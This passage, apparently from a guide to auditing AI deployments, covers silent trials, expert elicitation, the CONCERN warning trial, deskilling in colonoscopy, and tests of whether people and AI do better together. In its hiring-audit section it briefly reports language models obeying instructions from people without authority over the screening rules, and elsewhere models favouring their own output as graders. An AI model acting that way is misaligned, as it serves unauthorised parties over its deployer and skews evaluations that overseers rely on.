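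The trial has to last long enough to include enough real cases. If a unit has two dangerous falls in oxygen a week, it will take almost three years to collect 300. A twelve-week trial would include about 24, and even if the system caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 12%. A trial of that length is a good way to check whether the data arrive and how many alerts there would be, but it can't measure rare misses well. Several hospitals running the same version could pool their cases.

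The team also has to decide beforehand what to do if the system flags an untreated patient who seems to be in danger. A clinician outside the unit could review the most serious flags each day and call the ward if necessary. The team should record each call, because a patient who gets help as a result no longer provides a fair comparison. Since the system processes real patients' data throughout, the hospital needs the same legal basis and security as for full use.

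Agents are harder to test silently. If an agent's e-mail isn't sent, it gets no reply, and the team can't observe what the agent would have done next. A realistic copy of the live environment, which Huo and colleagues recommend, is the better test for agents. No silent trial can show how staff would respond to the outputs, because staff never see them.

### Findings that stop a project and findings a team can repair

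Almost every audit turns up faults in the data. They should stop a project if nobody can repair them with the time and money available, or if the deployer can't tell whether a repair has worked. The same fault may be fatal to one plan and a nuisance in another:

| Finding | Stop if | Repair if |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing at the moment of decision | It comes into existence only afterwards | Staff can enter it sooner, or the system performs well enough without it |
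| The deployer has no right to use the data | The law forbids the use, or the people concerned have refused | A new agreement or a narrower set of data would be lawful |
| There are too few real cases | The decision is safety-critical and even pooled records would take years to collect | Other sites can contribute, or an independent safeguard can catch the misses |
| A group is missing from the data | The system will have to handle that group and nobody can test it | The team can collect the data, or staff can reliably keep the group out of the system's use |
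| The reference answer measures something else | No record or expert judgement comes closer | A better measure is available for the same cases |
| Experts disagree | They still disagree after agreeing on a definition | The cause was unclear wording |
| The test contained leakage | Without it, the system is no better than present practice | A clean test gives an acceptable result |
| The provider won't describe its test data | The deployer can't test the system itself | The deployer can run its own test before it commits |

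The auditors should apply the table to each function separately. The hospital might have to give up muting oxygen alarms because it lacks real cases, but still go ahead with forecasting sensor orders. After any repair, somebody has to repeat the measurement that exposed the fault, on records the team didn't use for the repair.

A project that stops for lack of data may be worth reconsidering later. If the hospital keeps its alarm logs for longer than 90 days and asks nurses to record whether each alarm in a random sample needed action, it could have a usable archive in a year or two for whichever tool it considers then.

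## Checking that the expertise to design the AI's role exists

To design a useful role for the AI, someone has to know which part of the work is hard, which cues skilled staff use, and what kind of help would mislead them. Without that knowledge, a hospital with an excellent archive of alarms could still build a tool that its nurses don't need. The developers might decide to rank alarms by urgency because the archive suits that task, but experienced nurses may already do this well by ear. They may have far more trouble with a patient who is slowly getting worse while every reading stays within its limits, and a ranked list of alarms wouldn't help with that. The developers could also mislead nurses by smoothing the oxygen curve to make the trend easier to read, because smoothing removes the jagged line by which some nurses recognise a loose finger clip.

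### Where in the job the AI could help

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Auditors can use the stages to list several augmentation functions before anyone settles on one. For a nurse with two intensive care patients, the list might look like this:

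| Stage | Possible function | Local knowledge that should shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Show the past hour's oxygen readings beside each alarm | A jagged line often means a loose clip, so the display must not smooth it |
| Analysing it | Estimate the chance that the patient will need more breathing support within four hours | Readings dip for a few minutes whenever staff turn a patient |
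| Choosing what to do | Suggest checking the clip, repositioning the patient or calling a doctor | One doctor covers three units at night, so nurses call earlier than the guideline says |
| Acting | Page the doctor once the nurse agrees | Doctors answer a page faster if it gives a reason |

To choose among these functions, the team can ask several nurses to review 20 recent cases that went badly and mark the stage at which each went wrong. If nobody saw a crucial reading in 3 cases, and staff saw the readings but misjudged them in 11, a better display could have helped in at most 3 of the 20. The team should then look for a function at the analysis stage, even if the provider demonstrated only displays.

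Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effects on the people who use it, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of errors. Where those consequences are serious, they favour automating decisions less than the gathering and analysis of information. This is sensible, but the stages overlap in practice. A ranked list of alarms formally belongs to the analysis stage, but once nurses work down it without thinking, it determines which patients they see first.

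### Four kinds of expertise and four tests

The design needs four kinds of expertise. Domain experts know the work. Human factors specialists study how people perceive, decide and make mistakes when they use equipment. Specialists in data and machine learning know what a model can learn from the records and how it is likely to fail. Lawyers know what the deployer may do and who is answerable for the result. In a small office one person may cover two of these. Auditors can find out whether each kind is present by asking a question that is hard to answer without it:

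| Expertise | A question about the alarm tool | An answer that should worry the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Which falls in oxygen recover without help, and how do nurses tell? | "The model will learn that." |
| Human factors | What will a nurse notice on this screen while she is busy with another patient? | "Everyone will get training." |
| Data and machine learning | What does the tool do when an input arrives late or not at all? | "It's 95% accurate." |
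| Legal | Who is answerable if a patient dies after the tool mutes an alarm? | "The supplier is compliant." |

For each kind of expertise, auditors should also check that the people providing it have enough time and seniority to influence the project, because even good answers are no use otherwise. The plan has to name these people, since "clinical input" could mean anyone. For a domain expert, it should also state when that person last did the work, because a manager who left the ward eight years ago may never have used the current monitors.

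These people also need protected time. If two nurses each spend four hours a week on the design for twelve weeks, the hospital has to pay for 96 hours of cover. If the budget doesn't include this, the nurses will do the work after their shifts or not at all.

Experts need the authority to change a design or refuse it. A written right of refusal helps, but auditors learn more by asking what happened the last time an expert objected. If nobody can remember an objection that changed anything, the experts are probably there to endorse other people's decisions.

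Finally, at least one expert has to know the site. A nurse who advises the provider may be excellent at her job but never have visited this unit. Auditors can test this by asking an expert to predict what an observer would see on the next night shift, such as how long staff take to answer a low-priority alarm, and then watching the shift. Spending a few days watching the work, as Barry's team did, is worth the time because it replaces guesses with observations.

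### Drawing out what experts can't easily explain

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they use it but can't readily state it. A nurse who calls a doctor early may say only that the patient "didn't look right". In *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research on what triggers such worry, hoping to put the intuition into words. The triggers can be quite specific. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) mention a patient who grows paler while needing slightly more oxygen, and one whose blood pressure recovers more slowly than usual after a nurse repositions him.

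Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, infer and decide. An ordinary workflow map, by contrast, records mainly what they visibly do. One of the best-known methods is the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor set out in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989). The interviewer takes an expert through one real incident several times, in more depth each time. With an intensive care nurse, the interview might go like this:

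1. The interviewer asks for an incident that the nurse handled herself and in which experience made a difference, because routine cases tend to produce textbook answers. She chooses a night when she called a doctor 40 minutes before any alarm sounded.
2. She tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then tells it back to her, and she corrects it.
3. They draw a timeline and mark each point at which she could have acted differently. She turned the patient at 02:10, noticed at 02:25 that his blood pressure was still low, gave him slightly more oxygen at 02:30, and called the doctor at 02:40.
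4. At each point, the interviewer asks what she saw and heard, what she expected to happen, what else she considered, and whether an earlier case came to mind. She explains that the pressure of such patients usually recovers within five minutes of turning. The delay worried her more than the low value.
5. The interviewer changes the facts. Would she have called if the pressure had recovered but the patient had still needed more oxygen? What would a nurse in her first year have missed? What false reading would have fooled her?

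An interview of this kind takes about two hours, and the analysis takes longer. For each decision, the team writes down the cue, what it meant, where it appears in the records, and the mistake a beginner would make. The team then looks for the same cues in other incidents and in other nurses' accounts. If the nurses interpret a cue differently, the team has the same problem as when experts disagree on labels.

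In this example, the tool could use the nurse's cue only if it had a record of when she turned the patient. The Charité team had found such records unreliable. A hospital with the same problem could install a sensor in the bed, or leave this judgement to the nurse and tell her that the tool doesn't cover it. Without the interview, the developers might have trained a model on blood pressure alone and never learned that it lacked this cue.

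When people recall incidents, they mostly remember the hunches that proved right, so interviewers should also ask about worries that came to nothing and patients whose decline surprised everyone. Experts may also describe cues they mistakenly believe they use, so the team should check each cue against past cases before building anything on it.

Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, goes further. He argues that human expertise is most valuable before a system goes live, because late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent. His example is a system that looks for threatening vehicles. A white van isn't suspicious by itself, but officers may single one out because of how, where and when it is driven. Santoro holds that if such cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can and should build them into the model. His supporting cases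 are invented, and the approach can work only with recorded cues. A hospital warning system offers a better test of the idea.

### CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' behaviour

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. Its designers knew that worried nurses check a patient more often and write more down than the rules require. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that nurses could circle a value in red on a paper chart, but electronic records had no equivalent, and colleagues rarely looked at nurses' comments. The designers searched the records for behaviour that showed the same concern, tested which patterns predicted patients' outcomes, and displayed the result to the whole team.

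CONCERN's developers built the model on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours and displays a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. Staff can open the icon to see the reasons for the score, but no alert interrupts them. Of the four stages, CONCERN helps with analysis and leaves choices and actions to people. It also requires no extra charting, as the clinicians in Barry's study had asked.

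Rossetti's team tested CONCERN in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 37 units to display the score and 37 to continue as usual, and ran the trial for a year in each system between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays, 33,024 of them in the CONCERN group. It excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

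The CONCERN group had 181 deaths and the usual-care group had 265. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because staff recognised sick patients sooner. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups.

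The absolute benefit looks smaller because few patients died in either group. NEJM Journal Watch gives unadjusted death rates of 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care rate gives about one fewer for every 295, which would still be a large effect for a coloured icon. The preprint's reported 11.2% reduction in length of stay also needs correcting, because its own ratio of 0.914 and its averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both give 8.6%.

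The way the trial counted deaths is a more serious complication. The analysis stopped at each patient's first bad event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there counted only as a transfer. Since CONCERN increased transfers, it may have moved some deaths out of the count, but this can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care group's rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had 505 transfers and 181 deaths. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, most of the difference in deaths would remain. A count of all deaths in both groups would still be better evidence.

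The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with a similar display based on vital signs alone, so it supports the system as a whole but can't show how much the nurses' knowledge contributed. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (2026), a review of randomised trials, notes that a warning system's benefit may depend on the whole process from detection to response.

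CONCERN's dependence on nurses also makes it fragile. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* quotes Rossetti as saying it "would not work without" nurses' decisions and expert opinions. If a hospital cut its nursing staff or bought software that wrote the nurses' notes for them, documentation patterns could change and the score might lose its meaning. Rossetti and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in countries with different nursing practices. A hospital buying CONCERN would need someone who knows how its nurses document concern.

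### Six conditions for augmentation

A function can suit the experts' way of working and still make the job as a whole worse. Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from a workshop of researchers, companies and officials, argue that organisations should judge the whole redesigned workflow and not single tasks. They propose six conditions for genuine augmentation, which an auditor could apply to the alarm tool as follows:

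| Condition | What it requires | A question about the alarm tool |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | A gain that remains after counting review, exceptions, rework and recovery | Do nurses save more time than they spend checking the tool? |
| Meaningful human control | People with the competence, time, information and authority to detect errors, overrule the system and work without it | Can a nurse see every mute and lift it at once? |
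| Clear accountability and recovery | An owner for each decision, and a fallback | Who restores the alarms if the tool freezes at night? |
| Deepening learning | Continued opportunities to build expertise and judgement | Will new nurses still learn to judge alarms themselves? |
| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and routes to senior ones | Does the plan remove posts in which nurses learn intensive care? |
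| Job purpose | Work that people find motivating and can influence | Does the tool take over tasks that nurses value or tasks that they dislike? |

The first three conditions apply at design, at launch and at every later review. The other three need repeated observation. A workflow can therefore qualify as augmentation on its first day and stop qualifying years later, even if the software hasn't changed.

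An AI tool's net value is easy to overstate. If the alarm tool saves a nurse 40 minutes a shift but she spends 25 minutes checking the alarms it muted and 10 dealing with exceptions, she gains 5 minutes. Wu and colleagues find that official figures from Singapore don't fully count the work of checking and repairing the AI's output. In those figures, 28.5% of firms had adopted AI, and 70.7% of those reported higher productivity.

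The white paper also names three properties of a task that should determine how much of it to delegate: how bad an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether a qualified person can inspect the output and recognise a failure. Domain expertise matters most for the last of these, verifiability. In the paper's example, an AI system interviews people for a social survey and does the initial coding of their answers into categories. The workshop participants wanted researchers to do this coding themselves, because anyone who has seen the AI's categories tends to anchor on them. Junior researchers also learn the craft by coding.

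The conditions come from discussion, and nobody has shown that workplaces that meet them do better. They are also very demanding as a definition of augmentation, because a tool that saved lives but made nursing duller would not qualify. A deployer could reasonably require answers to the first three questions before launch and treat the other three as effects to measure from the first day. The other three still matter because human control depends on skills that people may lose.

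### Whether the expertise will last

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI polyp detection in late 2021. They compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with examinations from the three months after, on days when the AI was off.

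Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that this was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so seasonal variation or a change in the patients could account for the drop. The study's data suggest that busier clinics could also explain it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so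 they couldn't check whether the doctors were hurrying. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before its introduction. Busier clinics could have lowered detection on all days, but a loss of skill that outweighed the AI's help could have produced the same pattern.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no significant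 difference in either group between the results before AI and those after its removal.

The Polish team measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian team measured doctors after AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their confidence intervals are compatible with a modest lasting loss, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), whereas the Polish figure was 0.69. However, the measures differ, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Together, the studies justify monitoring doctors' skill, but not assuming that AI will destroy it.

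Beginners may never acquire the skill at all. Wu and colleagues observe that the tasks easiest to hand to an AI system are often those on which junior staff develop their judgement. In a housing office, a new caseworker who would have sorted 1,000 repair reports a year might see only 200 if the AI handles the rest, and would then need five years to get a year's practice. Training with AI can also build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

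Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Before launch, a deployer can at least measure how well staff perform without AI, a baseline it can't reconstruct later. It can then schedule regular sessions without the system and repeat the measurement. Measuring a detection rate requires large samples. A clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. A smaller site could test staff on the same recorded cases every year, mixed with new ones so that staff don't learn the answers.

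### Whether stronger models make domain experts unnecessary

AI models now know more medicine, law and engineering than any one employee, so a deployer might ask a model to design the AI's role and skip the interviews. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this view in *TheoPhysEval*. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and software tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem. Several answers the team first marked wrong were right, because the experts' solutions contained errors, so an auditor would also be wrong to treat the local expert as infallible.

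However, the experts had already done much of the work by turning their research into questions with checkable answers. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches such a calculation only late, after deciding what to ask of a theory and how to turn that question into a calculation, and they conclude that research still requires human experts. Designing an AI's role consists largely of those earlier steps, and there is no answer key for the right function in a particular ward.

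The research group Epoch AI tested models on this less tidy kind of work, using tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Epoch found these shortfalls because people who knew the work graded the output by hand. The models would have been poor graders because they preferred their own output to better work by humans.

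The gap may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October an average of 65% for the leading models at the time, so the best score rose by 17 points in about a month. A deployer shouldn't base a five-year plan on the limits of today's models.

Local knowledge is a more durable reason to involve domain experts. Astra still solved 92% of the physics problems without web access, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have memorised much of the literature. But the literature doesn't cover how this unit's night doctor responds to pages, or that nurses on one corridor can't hear the central alarm. A model could learn such things by interviewing the staff, and might do so patiently and thoroughly, but the staff would still be the source. They would also have to judge whether the resulting design made sense on their ward.

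For now, it is probably best for experts and models to check each other. The hospital could give a model its workflow map and interview notes and ask which cues, failures or patient groups the team has overlooked. When the model and a nurse disagree, the team should look at what happened to similar patients instead of deferring to either. Only a test of nurses and the finished tool together can show how well nurses perform with it.

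### What to do when expertise is missing

If the project lacks one of the four kinds of expertise, the deployer can hire it, borrow it, narrow the AI's function or wait.

Hiring makes sense when the need is permanent. For instance, a hospital that expects to run ten AI tools could employ its own human factors specialist. Recruitment may take months, and the new specialist won't know the site, so the hospital should pair her with a nurse who does.

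Borrowing experts is quicker than hiring or training them. A university may lend a machine learning specialist for a few weeks, and several housing offices could share a lawyer. The provider can also supply experts, but they have an interest in the sale, so they shouldn't be the only ones to judge the design. Borrowed experts leave, so the contract should cover their return when the provider changes the model or the data start to drift.

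The deployer can often narrow the function until the people it has can design and check it. If nobody at the hospital can explain which drops in oxygen recover on their own, the tool should not mute alarms, but it could still show the past hour's readings beside each alarm. A housing office without a gas engineer to consult could use AI to sort repair reports by trade and let its caseworkers judge urgency. The office would have to make sure that a gas leak filed under "plumbing" still reached someone quickly.

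The deployer should wait when the missing expertise is local and the people who have it can't spare the time. It can bring in legal, technical and human factors expertise, but no outsider can replace the nurses who know the unit. If they are too short-staffed to give four hours a week to the design, they are unlikely to have time to check the tool's output either. The hospital should record what would have to change, such as filling two vacancies on the night shift, and set a date to reconsider. Meanwhile, it can start the interviews with nurses who are about to retire, since their knowledge will be harder to get once they leave.

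## Checking whether people and AI do better together

Nurses may not notice when a tool is wrong, even if they helped design it, and many plans depend on them noticing. If the hospital lists "the nurse will overrule a bad suggestion" as a safeguard, auditors need evidence that nurses would do this. They can get some before launch by giving staff past cases in which the AI's output is wrong and counting how often staff correct it.

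Separate scores for the nurses and the tool don't show whether they do better together. Suppose nurses judge 80% of cases correctly, the tool judges 85% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 68% of cases and both are wrong in 3%, so they disagree in the other 29%. Together they could score anywhere from 97%, if the nurses always chose the right answer in those disagreements, down to 68%, if they always chose the wrong one, which is well below the 80% the nurses achieve alone.

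### What misleading predictions did to nurses' judgement

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran one of the largest tests of this kind and published it in npj Digital Medicine in June 2025. They describe it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases under four conditions. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency care, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. In every condition, participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results and rated their concern from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

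Good judgement meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages compare the shift in participants' concern with the gap between their average ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies when they worked without AI. They aren't error rates. Suppose the gap was 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowered participants' concern about an emergency by 3 points, the effect would be 100% worse, because they would be about as concerned about that patient as about one who was in no danger.

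Participants also misjudged cases that nurses without AI handled easily, so a reviewer's unaided skill doesn't reliably predict whether she will catch the AI's errors. Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. The team's follow-up analyses suggest that participants were trying but couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

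Most of the students were undergraduates, and licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the sample. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 nurses are too few to show how well experienced intensive care staff would resist a bad prediction. Participants also couldn't see the patient in person. Because the two ranges describe the AI at its best and worst, a hospital can't use them to estimate the harm in an ordinary month.

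Other experiments suggest that the problem is not confined to students. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which even very experienced mammogram readers were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong.

Training may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment.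 If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

### When the combination wins

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

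In one of the pooled experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons in which researchers also tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between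 experiments, and the team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

If the law or the stakes rule out letting the AI act alone, a deployer should mainly compare how its staff perform with the AI to how they perform now. If the AI could act alone, the deployer should also check whether adding a human reviewer makes the results worse. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if there is evidence that she stops the most harmful errors.

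In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, divided the work this way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent lower-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among 105,934 women, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The trial showed that the combination beat present practice, but it didn't test the software alone.

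The same review describes a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is now an old model, but a better one wouldn't necessarily help doctors who don't know when to follow it.

People may need practice to learn this. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants got this feedback and the AI explained its outputs, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse together than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately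 varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain these results.

People can also lose the benefit of AI by ignoring it. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first judgements and the AI. In one study of bowel lesions, accuracy was 77% for the doctors' first judgements, 73% for the AI and 80% for the final decisions. The largest gain, about nine points, came from a study with only 12 X-rays.

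In the other four studies, the AI was better than the doctors, and the final decisions were worse than the AI's. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest that the decisions fell short because doctors rejected correct advice. On knee scans, doctors whose first judgement was right kept it in 202 of the 223 cases where the AI was wrong. When their first judgement was wrong and the AI was right, they still kept it in 238 of 284 cases. In all four studies, doctors who were wrong at first rejected the AI's correct advice more often than they took it. Asking for a first judgement may protect people from bad advice but also make them more likely to reject good advice, so a deployer that plans to work this way should count how often each happens.

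### What a hiring audit shows about delegation

How much a reviewer can correct also depends on what the AI gives her to check. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) audited language models as screeners of job applications, using 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Each job had one CV with exactly the required qualifications and 14 variants that lacked some of these or had extra ones. Fifteen domain experts checked whether the variants were weaker or stronger as intended, with 81% agreement on average. Four models then judged the CVs in six ways: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two CVs, and a ranking of four.

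The scores reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail decisions did. After the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time. Pass/fail decisions alone would not have alerted an employer to the missing qualifications. Checklists are easier to verify in principle, but the models' success rates in spotting missing requirements ranged from 26% to 87%. When comparing two CVs, all four models favoured the one presented second, and two of them chose the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

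The audit found no overall effect of the names on the CVs, although some individual scores differed sharply. Roy and colleagues also found that the models sometimes followed instructions from people who had no authority to change the screening rules, and that clear permissions reduced this by different amounts in different models.

A model that returns a pass or fail makes the whole judgement. If it returns a score, the employer still chooses the cut-off, and if it returns a checklist, a recruiter can compare each entry with the CV. But as Roy and colleagues point out, how much an employer has delegated depends on what happens to the output. If software rejects everyone whose checklist has a gap, the AI is making the decision in practice. A recruiter who opens only the shortlisted CVs has delegated every rejection, even if the job description calls for human review.

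The audit included no recruiters, so it can't show whether they would catch more errors with a checklist than with a score. An employer could find out by testing both with its own staff.

### A small joint test

Morey, Rayo and Woods have been developing a method called Joint Activity Testing since 2020, mostly in studies with 20 to 30 participants. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), it must at least test people and AI together and include cases in which the AI performs well, moderately and badly. A deployer can meet both requirements in a small study.

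For the alarm project, suppose the tool estimates whether a patient will soon need more breathing support. The auditors run it on past cases with reliable reference answers and choose ten that it got right with high confidence, ten in which its confidence was low (its estimate was close to the alert threshold) and ten that it got wrong with high confidence. The logs of a silent trial are a good source of such cases. If they contain too few errors, the team can plant some, but *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that planted errors can make error detection look better than it is.

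Twelve nurses take part, including some who are new to the unit, because the tool may affect new and experienced nurses differently. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. After a few practice cases with feedback, each nurse judges all 30 test cases once, half with the tool and half without, and doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Six nurses use the tool on one half of the cases and the other six use it on the other half, so every case gets six judgements with the tool and six without. The screen, the time limit and the interruptions should be as close as possible to those on the ward.

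The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| The tool's output | Tool alone | Nurses without the tool | Nurses with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 10 of 10 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Unsure | 6 of 10 | 39 of 60 (65%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Confidently wrong | 0 of 10 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |

The last row tests the claim that nurses will catch the tool's errors. The nurses corrected only 35% of these errors, although they judged 70% of the same cases correctly on their own. Without the middle column, the hospital might have assumed the cases were simply hard.

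The team should report each row separately, because an overall average depends on the mix of cases. Across all 180 judgements in each column, the nurses score 70% without the tool and 63% with it, but the auditors deliberately included many cases that the tool gets wrong. If the tool is confidently right in 88% of live cases, unsure in 8% and confidently wrong in 4%, the nurses' expected scores are 74% without it and 86% with it.

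Even an average with the right mix can hide harm. Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in 90% of cases and lowers it by 40 points in the other 10%. The average change is

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = +0.5 points.

In 1,000 cases, staff with the tool get 45 more right in the larger group and 40 more wrong in the smaller one. If the 45 are avoided false alarms, the 40 are missed emergencies, and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool prevents 45 false alarms but causes as much harm as 2,000.

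A test of this size can reveal only large effects. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 35-point loss would run from about 18 to 52 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 60 judgements in each cell come from the same twelve nurses and ten cases. The test may also overstate how well the nurses would catch the tool's errors on the ward. The tool is wrong in 14 of the 30 test cases, so they soon learn to be suspicious, whereas on the ward they might see dozens of correct outputs before an error.

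### The reviewer's workload

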